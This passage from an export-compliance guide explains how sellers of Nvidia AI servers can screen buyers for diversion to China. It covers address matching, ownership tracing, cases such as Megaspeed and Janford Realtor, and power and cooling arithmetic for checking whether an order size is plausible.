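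Two of the Hong Kong entries from October 2025 show why the standard form matters. Address 17 is "Rm. 1605A" and Address 18 is "Room 1605", both in the Ho King Commercial Center in Mong Kok. Software that compares whole lines of text could miss Room 1605 if it were written as "Flat 1605, 2-16 Fa Yuen St." Software that ignored unit numbers would flag every tenant in the building. These entries do not create a license requirement for a company in Room 1203, but a company in Room 1605B should expect questions.

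Two companies on BIS's *Unverified List* share an address, Komitas 26/114 in Yerevan, Armenia. The list covers foreign companies that BIS could not verify in earlier transactions. If a third company ordered servers from that address, screening only its name would not reveal the connection.

The government updates the combined list every morning at 5:00 Eastern time. Large server orders can take months to fill, so a seller should repeat the search just before shipping. BIS usually gives some relief for goods already on their way. For example, when a rule took effect in June 2024, shipments aboard a carrier that day had one month to arrive.

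Banks can also check addresses, and may see a payer's address that the seller never does. BIS has advised them to screen both names and addresses against certain restricted-party lists when a cross-border payment probably relates to US exports, according to K2 Integrity's *First-Ever Targeted Guidance on Financial Institutions' Compliance with Export Administration Regulations*.

### Why thousands of honest companies share an address

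Shared addresses produce most of the false alarms, because a corporate-services firm can legally register thousands of companies at its own office. The New York Times reported in 2012 that 1209 North Orange Street in Wilmington, Delaware, was the legal address of at least 285,000 businesses, including Apple and Google. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office counted 18,857 companies at Ugland House, an office building in the Cayman Islands.

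Analysts who link company records give a shared detail less weight the more common it is. Suppose a listed company has reopened under a new name in a city with a million companies. Before looking at addresses, a seller thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a given buyer is that company. Suppose also that a renamed company keeps its old address one time in five.

An address match deserves far more attention in a small suite than in a large services office, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the address is a services office with 5,000 tenants, an honest buyer has a 0.5 percent chance of being there by coincidence. A match is 40 times more likely if the buyer is the renamed company, but it raises the chance that the buyer is that company to only about 0.4 percent. If the address is a suite with four tenants, the same calculation gives about 83 percent.

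Other matching details also mean less when many companies share them. A filing agent may act for thousands of companies, so sharing one means little. A shared direct phone number is stronger evidence because it is much rarer. A shared officer falls in between, since some people serve as nominee directors of hundreds of companies. A checker who finds a match at a crowded address should therefore look for a rarer link before drawing conclusions. The number of tenants doesn't matter for BIS's address-only entries, where every tenant needs a license.

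### Websites

BIS's red flags include a thin online presence and mismatched language versions, but BIS does not say which mismatches count.

A free domain lookup shows when a web address was registered, and the checker can add that date to the company's timeline. A domain registered a few weeks before a $20 million order is worth asking about, though new companies have new domains. For an older domain, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, can show whether it used to belong to an unrelated business.

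A checker can look for copied material by searching for a few distinctive sentences in quotation marks and running the photographs through a reverse image search. Honest resellers often copy Nvidia's product descriptions, so copying is more serious when it involves the company itself, such as its history, its customers or a photograph of "our data center" that belongs to someone else. Original text is only weak evidence that a company is legitimate, because an AI model can now write a convincing website in minutes.

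If the company's website has versions in different languages, the checker should compare the address, parent, customers and line of business given in each, using machine translation if necessary. Translations often lag behind, so an old phone number or a missing news item is not unusual. A difference in the business itself is harder to explain, such as an English page that offers cloud computing in Texas and a Chinese page that offers to obtain servers for customers in Shenzhen.

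Some honest companies have only a bare website. A start-up may be keeping quiet before its launch, and a company that owns a single data center may have no reason to advertise. Landlords, lenders or customers can vouch for such companies instead.

### Engineers and the questions they ask

A front can rent an address and put up a website in an afternoon, but it would struggle to hire a working engineering team. A GPU cluster needs network engineers to connect the servers, storage specialists to keep data flowing to the chips, and administrators to run the software that divides the machines among users. Somebody also has to replace failed parts. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, most of them from hardware faults. At that rate, a cluster of 64 eight-GPU servers would be interrupted about every four days.

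Engineers usually leave traces, so a checker can look for professional profiles, job advertisements, conference talks and contributions to public software projects. It also helps to check whether an engineer's record predates the company and includes similar work. None of ALX's three known staff held a technical post, but a company that intended to run hundreds of H100s would have needed technical staff.

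A small operator may have no such staff because it pays a contractor or the data center to do the work. In that case the seller can ask to see the contract and speak to the contractor's engineer.

The most useful test may be an ordinary technical call before the sale. An operator who has to make the servers work will normally want to know:

- how much power each rack draws and which connectors it needs
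- whether the servers use air or liquid cooling, and at what temperatures
- which network switches and cables are compatible
- how quickly the seller replaces a failed GPU, and whether it keeps spares nearby
- how to test the machines on arrival
- whether deliveries can be timed to match the opening of the data hall

A buyer who asks only about price, quantity and delivery date is not behaving like an operator. BIS's general red flags include similar behavior, such as being unfamiliar with the product or refusing installation. Experienced operators sometimes have their own technicians install the chips, but they can explain how. Resellers may also ask few technical questions, so the seller should talk to the reseller's customer.

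A front company can prepare for a list of questions, so the seller should follow up on details that it can check elsewhere. For example, it can ask the buyer which hall the servers will go into, then ask the data center the same question.

### An invented buyer

Suppose Calder Ridge Compute, an invented company, orders 48 B200 servers for about $20 million. It was formed in Delaware in March 2025, so it raises the same red flags about its formation date as most neoclouds do.

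Calder Ridge's registered address is a filing agent's office in Wilmington, a detail the seller can ignore. Its Houston office, Suite 410, belongs to a coworking company. Calder Ridge says its staff work remotely, which is plausible. It wants delivery to a freight company's warehouse in Dallas because, it says, its data hall in Fort Worth isn't ready. The seller finds the data center's phone number independently and calls. The operator says Calder Ridge asked for a quote but never signed anything.

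Suite 410 does not match the address of any restricted party. About 300 other companies use the suite, so sharing it means little. But one of them, an electronics trader, has the same phone number and manager as Calder Ridge. The trader's website also lists a Hong Kong branch, whose room number differs by one letter from that of an address on the Entity List. Calder Ridge does not use the listed address, so the listing does not impose a license requirement on this sale. The seller still has to find out whether Calder Ridge is buying for someone who does use it.

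The Calder Ridge domain is five months old. The site's English text is original, but the Chinese version advertises "server sourcing for mainland clients". The site names one engineer, who spent six years running a university cluster. On a call, she asks sensible questions about cooling and network switches, but says she is a consultant on a data center planned for next year and has never heard of an order for 48 servers.

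The registered address, the coworking office and the young domain no longer matter much. The seller should hold the order until it has an explanation for the missing contract, the shared phone number, the Chinese page and the engineer's answer. The explanation could be innocent, since the manager may run a lawful trading business with Chinese customers and be starting a separate cloud company too early and rather badly. To find out, the seller needs to know who owns the two companies and whose money is paying for the servers.

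## Finding out who owns and controls the buyer

Whether to sell to Calder Ridge, our invented buyer, now depends on who owns it and who is paying. The ownership check is the first that can determine on its own whether a sale needs a license.

### The ultimate parent test

The license requirement for buyers with a parent in China or another D:5 country applies everywhere outside the United States. BIS restated the requirement on May 31, 2026, and its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed on June 17 that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips, which is how most buyers get them.

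A seller can break this rule without knowing it. The 2023 version applied only when the seller had "knowledge" of the Chinese parent. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* points out that the version BIS was enforcing in May 2026 had no such condition, so BIS could penalize even a seller whose customer had lied about its owners. Good records of an ownership check would presumably still help the seller when BIS set the penalty. BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so sellers should check whether the current text requires knowledge.

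BIS has also written a percentage test for companies whose owners are on the Entity List, called the Affiliates Rule, but has suspended it along with Red Flag 29. Under the rule, the restrictions would extend automatically to any company in which listed parties hold at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together (BIS, 2025). If the rule returns, a seller will need to apply both this test and the headquarters test. Two listed shareholders with 25 percent each would trigger the Affiliates Rule even if neither was the parent, while an unlisted parent in Shenzhen would trigger only the headquarters test.

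### The dispute over May 2025 to May 2026

BIS issued its May 2026 guidance during a dispute over whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had been free to buy the best American chips for the past year. The answer depends on where the regulations placed the parent test. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. An anonymous paper dated May 29, 2026, concluded that the parent test had lapsed too, and that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that the guidance appeared two days later, on a Sunday, after the paper had circulated in Washington.

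Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that administration officials disagreed about whether the loophole had existed. A BIS official said it never had, and that anyone who shipped without a license had violated the controls. Other officials believed that such shipments had been legal until the guidance came out. The anonymous paper also claimed, without evidence, that BIS had confirmed the loophole to one company in a written advisory opinion. The BIS official called this false, but said the agency was still checking its records for any other written confirmation.

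One chip-industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips through the gap that year, while Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. Nvidia dismissed the gap as a "social media story" and said its partners had always acted as though it didn't exist. Nvidia could not have used the gap for direct sales, because the Commerce Department had sent it a letter requiring a license, but the companies that build its chips into servers might have.

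BIS probably has the better argument about the text, since an agency does not repeal a rule by ceasing to enforce it. But it took a year to tell exporters that the parent test still applied. A checker who finds that a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia bought Blackwell servers in late 2025 should therefore ask what the company told the seller. If the company openly named its parent, it may have believed the sale was lawful. BIS has also said that, "until further notice", genuine data-center operators need not stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance.

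### Nominees and stand-ins

A nominee director is registered as a director but acts on another person's instructions, and a nominee shareholder holds shares for someone else. Both arrangements are common and usually lawful. Singapore and Malaysia each require a company to have at least one director who lives in the country, so a foreign owner typically hires one from a corporate-services firm. Banks hold shares as custodians for investors, and some wealthy families use nominees for privacy.

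A nominee becomes a stand-in when the buyer presents that person as the real owner or decision-maker. Several signs suggest this, though each sometimes appears in honest companies too.

| Sign | How to check it | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The director sits on many unrelated boards | Search the registry or a commercial database by the person's name | A services firm supplied the director to meet a residency rule |
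| The owner has no background in computing | Look up past employers; ask the owner to explain the business plan | The owner is an investor and has hired a manager |
| Someone else negotiates | Compare the names on emails and calls with the listed officers; ask for written authority | A consultant or the parent's purchasing team is handling the order |
| The shares changed hands recently | Read the registry filings; ask for the sale agreement and the price | A funding round, or a restructuring to comply with new rules |
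| An undisclosed party supplies the money | Compare the payer with the buyer; ask the lender or investor to confirm | A leasing company or parent is paying |

Multiple directorships are the weakest of these signs, because professional directors have dozens. The source of the money is usually the most informative. Someone who claims to own a company outright should be able to explain where it got the $20 million it is about to spend. A hired director can't explain this, but will normally admit to being hired and name the firm that arranged it.

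A low price for the shares is also worth questioning. Suppose a Chinese parent sells its Singapore subsidiary to a local manager for one dollar, a month before the subsidiary places a large order. One dollar could be a fair price if the manager also took on the subsidiary's debts. But if the former parent lent the subsidiary the money for the order, kept an option to buy the shares back or left its own people in charge, it has probably given up little control.

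### From a registry extract to a beneficial owner

The beneficial owner is the person who actually owns or controls a company. No public registry in the three countries below reliably lists this person, so a checker has to investigate to find out who it is.

| Registry | What anyone can see | What the public cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| US states | Formation date and registered agent; in California and Texas, usually officers or managers too | Generally the shareholders |
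| US Treasury (FinCEN) | Nothing | Beneficial owners of some foreign companies registered in the US |
| Singapore | Directors, secretary and shareholders; under 2025 reforms, whether a director or shareholder is a nominee | The person behind the nominee; the register of controllers, which generally covers stakes above 25 percent |
| Malaysia | Directors, shareholders and summary accounts | The register of beneficial owners, which generally covers stakes of 20 percent or more |

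The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have given the United States a much fuller register of company owners. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which expected about 32 million reports in the first year. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a state still have to report, and they may leave out American owners. The exemption made little difference to sellers, because Congress never meant the register to be public, but investigators lost a quick way to find out who is behind a company like Calder Ridge.

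**The seller starts with the buyer's own filings.** The seller finds no names in Delaware's registry. But Calder Ridge has an office in Houston and has registered to do business in Texas. Its Texas filing lists the manager whose name the seller already knows from the electronics trader. The seller asks for a signed ownership chart. According to the chart, a holding company in Singapore owns all of Calder Ridge.

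A seller can trace who owns the buyer by getting a registry extract for every company in the chain. For example, the seller buys the profile of the buyer's holding company from the Singapore registry. It shows that one individual holds 40 percent of the shares and a Malaysian company holds 60 percent. The Malaysian registry lists two siblings with 45 percent between them and a company in Shenzhen with the other 55 percent. The seller continues into the Chinese company registry until it reaches either individuals or a listed company, whose large shareholders generally have to identify themselves.

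**Control needs to be worked out separately from profit share.** The Shenzhen company's economic share of Calder Ridge is 55 percent of 60 percent, or 33 percent. Some screening tools multiply stakes this way and would report it as a minority owner. But the Shenzhen company can outvote everyone else in the Malaysian company. The Malaysian company can outvote the other shareholder in the Singapore company, which owns Calder Ridge outright. The Shenzhen company is therefore very likely the ultimate parent. If it were on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would give a similar result, because each company in the chain would become restricted and pass the restriction down to the next.

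**Control of a company doesn't always come from owning shares.** A lender may have the right to appoint directors, and a shareholder may have signed away its votes. The seller can ask for the shareholders' agreement, any large loan agreements and a list of the people who can sign for the bank account. US banks generally collect the names of a company's main owners when it opens an account, so the buyer should already have this information ready. A bank can compare those names with the people who give it instructions.

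A seller can compare the ownership chart with the details of the deal. In this example, the person who negotiated the price uses the Shenzhen company's email domain, which fits the chart. If the chart had ended with the individual in Singapore, the same email address would have been strong evidence that the buyer was hiding its parent.

Because of the Shenzhen parent, any export to Calder Ridge would need a license, and the seller has a stronger reason to find out why the Fort Worth data center has no contract. The parent doesn't make a sale within Texas unlawful.

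This method would probably have missed Hao Global. Its founder ran the company himself, and the court record contains no sign that his Chinese customers held shares in it. They controlled the purchase by paying for it. Checking only the shareholders will miss any straw buyer of this kind, so the ownership check should always include the source of the money.

### What "Global Shell Games" measured

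The best-known evidence on how easily people can hide behind companies comes from *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report that became a book in 2014. For the study, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 corporate-services firms in 182 countries. International standards called for these firms to identify their customers, normally from certified documents.

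The researchers randomly assigned which version of the email each firm received, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. The basic version came from a customer in a low-risk country. In other versions, the customer's background suggested corruption or terrorist financing, or the customer mentioned the identification rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Of the replies the researchers received, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent did not ask for any identity document. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no clear difference, but offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. The researchers did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later.

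The same three researchers later sent inquiries to banks around the world on behalf of shell companies, and found that the banks also paid little attention to how risky the customer looked. In April 2022 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards, reported that about half of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 percent were applying them effectively. Malaysia and Singapore have since tightened their rules, while the United States has narrowed its own. The 48 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a services firm would do today, but it is still a reason not to treat registration by a reputable firm as proof that anyone verified the owner.

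### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a difficult case because it has real data centers, a local owner on paper and a business that was largely lawful if it worked as described. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an affiliate of the Chinese online games company 7Road, and changed its name in March 2023, according to the company filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its sole shareholder is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023.

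The date stands out because BIS published its rule on Chinese parent companies in the same month, but timing alone is not enough to establish whether a sale is genuine or a sham.

The current filings of both companies list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers. One became a director of Swiftdata on October 31, 2023, and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. The other is secretary of both companies and shares an address with Swiftdata, which is ordinary for a company secretary in Singapore.

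The filings may not have shown who was running Megaspeed. Alice Huang (Huang Le in Chinese), a Chinese businesswoman, stopped being managing director in late 2023 after eight months, according to press reports cited by AsiaOne. Yet the US Commerce and Justice departments say that investigators interviewed her in June 2025 as the company's chief executive. She may have changed titles or returned to the job. Either way, a seller who compared the officers on file with the person leading the business would have had reason to ask about the difference.

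Megaspeed's accounts show that between 2023 and 2024 its revenue went from zero to $294 million, its loss grew from $21,283 to $20 million, and its assets grew about ninetyfold, from $33 million to $3 billion. But its cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investments in 2024 and just $10 million raised from financing in 2023. A company can acquire billions of dollars of equipment without spending its own cash if it leases the equipment, buys on credit or has someone else pay the supplier. All three can be legitimate, but in each case another party takes on most of the financial risk, and a checker should know who it is.

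The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. On its website, Megaspeed describes itself as an Nvidia cloud partner and offers access to H100 systems and to the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Renting such machines to Chinese customers from Malaysia was generally lawful until BIS introduced its remote-access rule in November 2026. Investigators therefore have to establish separately whether any chips physically went to China and whether Megaspeed was independent of a Chinese parent when it bought them.

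The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), Megaspeed was suspected of routing restricted chips to buyers in China. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected a site in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case. Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", and the home affairs ministry confirmed a year later that the investigation was continuing. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it does prosecute fraud, which can include lying to a supplier about who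 will receive the goods.

Nvidia said in 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites, had found a small commercial cloud business and had no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. By then, it had already stopped selling to the company. Nvidia may have stopped as a precaution, but anyone who relied on its statement would have wanted to know about the "no sell" decision.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with the US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It also says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that verifiable evidence does not support the press reports about its business. A census that matched serial numbers against sales records could largely settle whether the chips are where they should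 be, but it would not show who controls the company.

In late November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List along with other companies, including its parent, Swiftdata. License applications for all seven face a presumption of denial. One, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to protect its rights. The rule lists another, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, but "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, so a seller should screen for that name in both countries.

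As of late November, nobody had reported criminal charges against Megaspeed. By then the inquiry had also become political, following reports of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Senior House Democrats asked the Commerce Department to provide records by December 1 on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Justice Department's public statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

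### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Megaspeed's owner was Singaporean on paper, but CBS News reported on two American buyers whose corporate records showed Chinese ownership in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 25, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) identifies them as RiCloud AI and Aivres and adds that the US government has not accused either of wrongdoing.

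RiCloud AI runs a data-center business in San Jose and belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a company listed in Hong Kong. According to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, RiCloud AI is one of Nvidia's preferred partners, which gives it priority access to chips and technical support, and Nvidia's filings count sales to it as domestic. CBS also reported that the company's chief executive had graduated from a Chinese military university. The degree alone is weak evidence of who controls the company today, since such universities also train civilian engineers.

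Aivres, a server maker formerly called Inspur Systems, changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips*. A company might do this to hide the connection or to keep customers who would be put off by the old name. In either case, a seller can check for the connection by screening former names as well as current ones. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a parent's place on the Entity List does not automatically extend to its subsidiaries.

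Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS found some of the Chinese-owned American companies had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. This matters for the November 2026 rule's exclusion for US-headquartered buyers, because Morrison Foerster says a buyer can qualify through its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's.

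A San Jose company with a parent in China could claim that its own headquarters qualifies it for the exclusion, but it would gain little by doing so openly. The separate test for Chinese parents still requires a license for any shipment to it outside the United States. If it resold the servers to a Malaysian company, that company would be the end user, and the exclusion would not apply to it either. As written, the two rules together cover the resales that CBS described, if they happened after November 19.

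In practice, the exclusion works only if the exporter can establish that the buyer's American headquarters is real and that the buyer has no Chinese parent company, and US registries do not provide that information. A purchase inside the United States needs no license, whoever owns the buyer, so this check does not arise. In a November 12 letter, a group of senators urged the Commerce Department to address gaps involving the US subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Arnold & Porter (2025) had already advised sellers to identify the end user of AI chips even when the buyer is American.

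Chinese ownership alone does not make a company a front. A front hides who receives the chips, whereas reporters could find RiCloud AI's ownership in public filings. Chinese companies have ordinary reasons to run data centers in California, such as serving American customers, and US law lets them buy accelerators there. Fronts have good reason to avoid visible Chinese shareholders, and Hao Global apparently had none.

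The parent test depends on where companies have their headquarters, not on the ethnicity or citizenship of the people who own or run them. A Houston company does not have a Chinese parent merely because a Chinese citizen living in Houston personally owns it. A seller who turns customers away because of their names or ethnicity may break US civil rights law. Sellers can ask every customer the same questions about owners, money and end users. A Chinese-owned buyer that names its parent, shows where its money comes from and lets the seller confirm where the servers will run has answered these questions better than an American-owned buyer that refuses to answer.

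## Comparing the order with the buyer's business and data-center capacity

The ownership check fails when a front company's owners are buying for someone else, as Hao Global's founder was. A seller can still check whether the order makes sense for the buyer by comparing it with the buyer's business and finances, and then with the power, cooling and floor space of the site where the servers are supposed to run.

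### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor LLC, of Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real-estate transaction, according to the indictment summarized in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled the company and used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips, which they sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

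Ho, Li and a third man, Jing Chen, allegedly found customers in China before ordering through Janford and a second, unnamed American company. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that one of their several suppliers was a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products, whose chief executive and sole owner was the fourth defendant, Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama. Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2 million, according to a news report reposted by techyes.

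The first two exports allegedly sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors say the defendants lied about the destination, never applied for a license and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The Justice Department says the transfers funded the scheme, so a large part of the money probably went toward hardware, although FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* describes a similar sum as the scheme's earnings.

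All four defendants face one count of conspiring to violate export law and one of conspiring to launder money. The table lists the remaining counts.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Export violations | Smuggling | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | Co-owner of Janford; bought the chips | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Brian Raymond | Supplied chips through his own company | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Cham Li | Co-owner of Janford; found customers | 1 | 1 | None |
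| Jing Chen | Found customers and placed orders | 1 | 1 | None |

Each export or money-laundering count carries up to 20 years in prison, and each smuggling count up to 10. Agents arrested all four men in November 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) still described the charges as allegations in May 2026, when the government was seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. Any later pleas or verdicts would appear on the federal docket in Tampa.

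A few weeks after the arrests, President Trump announced that certain Chinese companies would be able to buy some of the same chips, according to FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports*. This probably doesn't help the defendants much, because they are charged with exporting without a license, and licenses granted later don't cover earlier shipments.

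### What Janford's suppliers could have seen

Any supplier that received an order from Janford could see that a real-estate company wanted data-center chips. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, called it "a round peg in a square hole". The company gave an address in an office building at Kennedy and Westshore boulevards. An A100 draws 250 to 400 watts, depending on the version, so 400 of them draw 100 to 160 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers. An ordinary office suite can't supply nearly that much power or remove that much heat.

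Raymond's company could see all this too, but prosecutors allege that he was part of the conspiracy. His suppliers would have seen much less. They were selling to a licensed distributor, for which a large order of Nvidia chips is normal. To learn of Janford, they would have had to ask for the next customer's name and address. BIS began to recommend this explicitly for these chips only in May 2025, after the first two exports. A vendor that dealt only with the second American company might never have come across Janford's name.

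If the money from China passed through Janford's own account, its bank was among those best placed to notice the mismatch, because it could have seen a Florida real-estate company receive wires from China and pay nearly $2 million to an electronics distributor.

In May 2025 Ho tried to change the company's name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to documents that FOX 13 cites. The new name would have made the mismatch less obvious, though a search of former names would still have revealed it.

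A company's name is weak evidence on its own. Rejecting every buyer with "realty" in its name would exclude Digital Realty, one of the world's largest owners of data centers. Checking what the company does is more useful. Anyone can look up Florida real-estate brokers' licenses online, but a company that only invests in its own property doesn't need one. A missing license would therefore have been only a reason to ask Janford about its business.

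### Whether the buyer needs this many chips

Banks, hospitals, oil companies and universities use AI accelerators, so a seller should not rule out a buyer just because its industry is unexpected. The seller should ask what the buyer will run on the chips and how it calculated the number it needs. An honest buyer has usually done this calculation already, because its finance department asked for it.

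Someone with a little technical knowledge can check the answer. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for every parameter (the adjustable numbers in the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

In practice, an H100 performs about 400 trillion of these operations per second. If a real-estate firm wants to adapt an open model with 8 billion parameters to 100 million tokens of property listings, it needs about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one server with eight H100s would finish in about 25 minutes. With 200 such servers, a company could train a model with 70 billion parameters from scratch on 2 trillion tokens in about 15 days. The real-estate firm could rent one server for an afternoon, so if it orders 200, it must have some other plan, and the seller needs to find out what it is.

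The estimate is rough, and it doesn't cover buyers who will serve a model to the public, whose needs depend on how many people use it, or cloud companies, whose needs depend on their customers. But an estimate that is off by a factor of three is still good enough to question an order a thousand times too large.

### Whether the buyer can afford them

A seller can multiply the number of servers by their price and compare the total with the buyer's accounts. In the pending case over servers supposedly for Thailand, the Justice Department alleges that one defendant ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. Only 600 held controlled chips, so those probably cost more than the average. The Wire China reports that Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, or about $23,000 per chip. The neocloud Voltage Park paid about $21,000 per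 chip. Hao Global's prices were therefore unremarkable, and a seller checking only for overpayment would not have noticed a problem.

Suppose a company orders 200 eight-H100 servers at $250,000 each, for a total of $50 million. Its latest accounts show revenue of $3 million and paid-up capital (the money shareholders have put in for their shares) of $100,000. The order is nearly 17 times its yearly revenue and 500 times its paid-up capital. A genuine neocloud might have similar ratios, but they show that the company can't be paying from its own resources, so somebody else must be funding the order.

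In Hao Global's case, a group of companies and people with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired more than $50 million, about a third of the value of the orders, according to the US attorney quoted by KEDT.

Running costs are harder for a front to account for than the purchase price. If a data center charges $180 a month for each kilowatt, hosting 200 H100 servers costs about $4.4 million a year, and electricity is often billed separately. A real operator has budgeted for this and can explain which income will cover it. A front needs money only until the servers leave the warehouse, so it may have a bank letter for the full $50 million purchase price but no plan to pay for hosting.

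The seller should get the accounts directly from the auditor and the funding letter from the lender. According to unproven allegations reported by Gerut, one defendant in the Thai case wrote that another company had a convincing website with pitch decks and financial records, and a second defendant replied that he had faked his own weeks earlier. The $170 million order fell through because of a supplier's compliance controls.

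### Power, cooling and floor space

Nvidia lists a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips. Other makers' eight-H100 servers have similar maximums. To find how many servers a site can run, the checker divides the power available for computing by the maximum draw of each server and rounds down.

A 200-kilowatt data-center lease can power 19 servers that draw 10.2 kilowatts each. An order for 200 of these servers needs 2,040 kilowatts, or about 2 megawatts, before cooling. A buyer with only the 200-kilowatt lease has no declared place to run the other 181.

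Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to the power the servers use. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.3, which is reasonable for a fairly modern site, the 200 servers need about 2.65 megawatts from the grid. The checker has to know whether a document gives the power for the whole site or only for the computers. A colocation contract, under which a company rents space and power in someone else's data center, usually counts only the computers' power, while a utility agreement covers the whole site.

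Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling system must remove about as many kilowatts of heat as the servers draw in power. 200 H100 servers need about 580 tons of refrigeration, the unit used on many American cooling plans. A building with only air conditioning can't run Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, however much power it has, because they need liquid cooling.

Floor space alone rarely shows whether a site can run the servers ordered. With four servers to a rack, 200 servers fill 50 racks and take up perhaps 150 square meters, including aisles, but each rack needs about 41 kilowatts. Many older data halls supply less than 10 kilowatts per rack, which is not enough to run even one of these servers at full load. A genuine photograph of a large, half-empty hall can therefore show a site that couldn't use the order.

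A small shortfall in data-center capacity is weak evidence of a front company. Manufacturers quote a server's maximum power draw, but an eight-H100 server measured during AI training in 2024 peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts. At that level, the 200-kilowatt lease would support 23 servers, and some operators limit the power their chips use, which lets them fit more. A buyer that has room for 19 servers but orders 25 may simply be planning tightly or buying spares.

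The same calculation would have been useful in the real cases. Hao Global's 7,000 chips would fill 875 servers and draw almost 9 megawatts, a load that an American landlord or utility would know about. Its first purchase, of 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo, needed about 600 kilowatts if the boards were full. Baseboards have to be installed in servers before use, so Lenovo could also have asked who would build the servers. The 600 controlled servers in the alleged Thai order would have drawn about 4 megawatts with A100s or 6 megawatts with H100s.

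### What 10 megawatts means in servers

BIS asks sellers to look more closely at data centers that can power more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. It doesn't convert that threshold into a number of chips, which changes with each generation. The table uses Nvidia's maximum power draw of 14.3 kilowatts for the DGX B200, an eight-chip Blackwell server, and about 120 kilowatts for a GB200 NVL72 rack.

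| System | If all 10 MW reaches the servers | If 10 MW is the whole site's supply, at a PUE of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-H100 server | 980 servers, 7,840 chips | 754 servers, 6,032 chips |
| Eight-B200 server | 699 servers, 5,592 chips | 537 servers, 4,296 chips |
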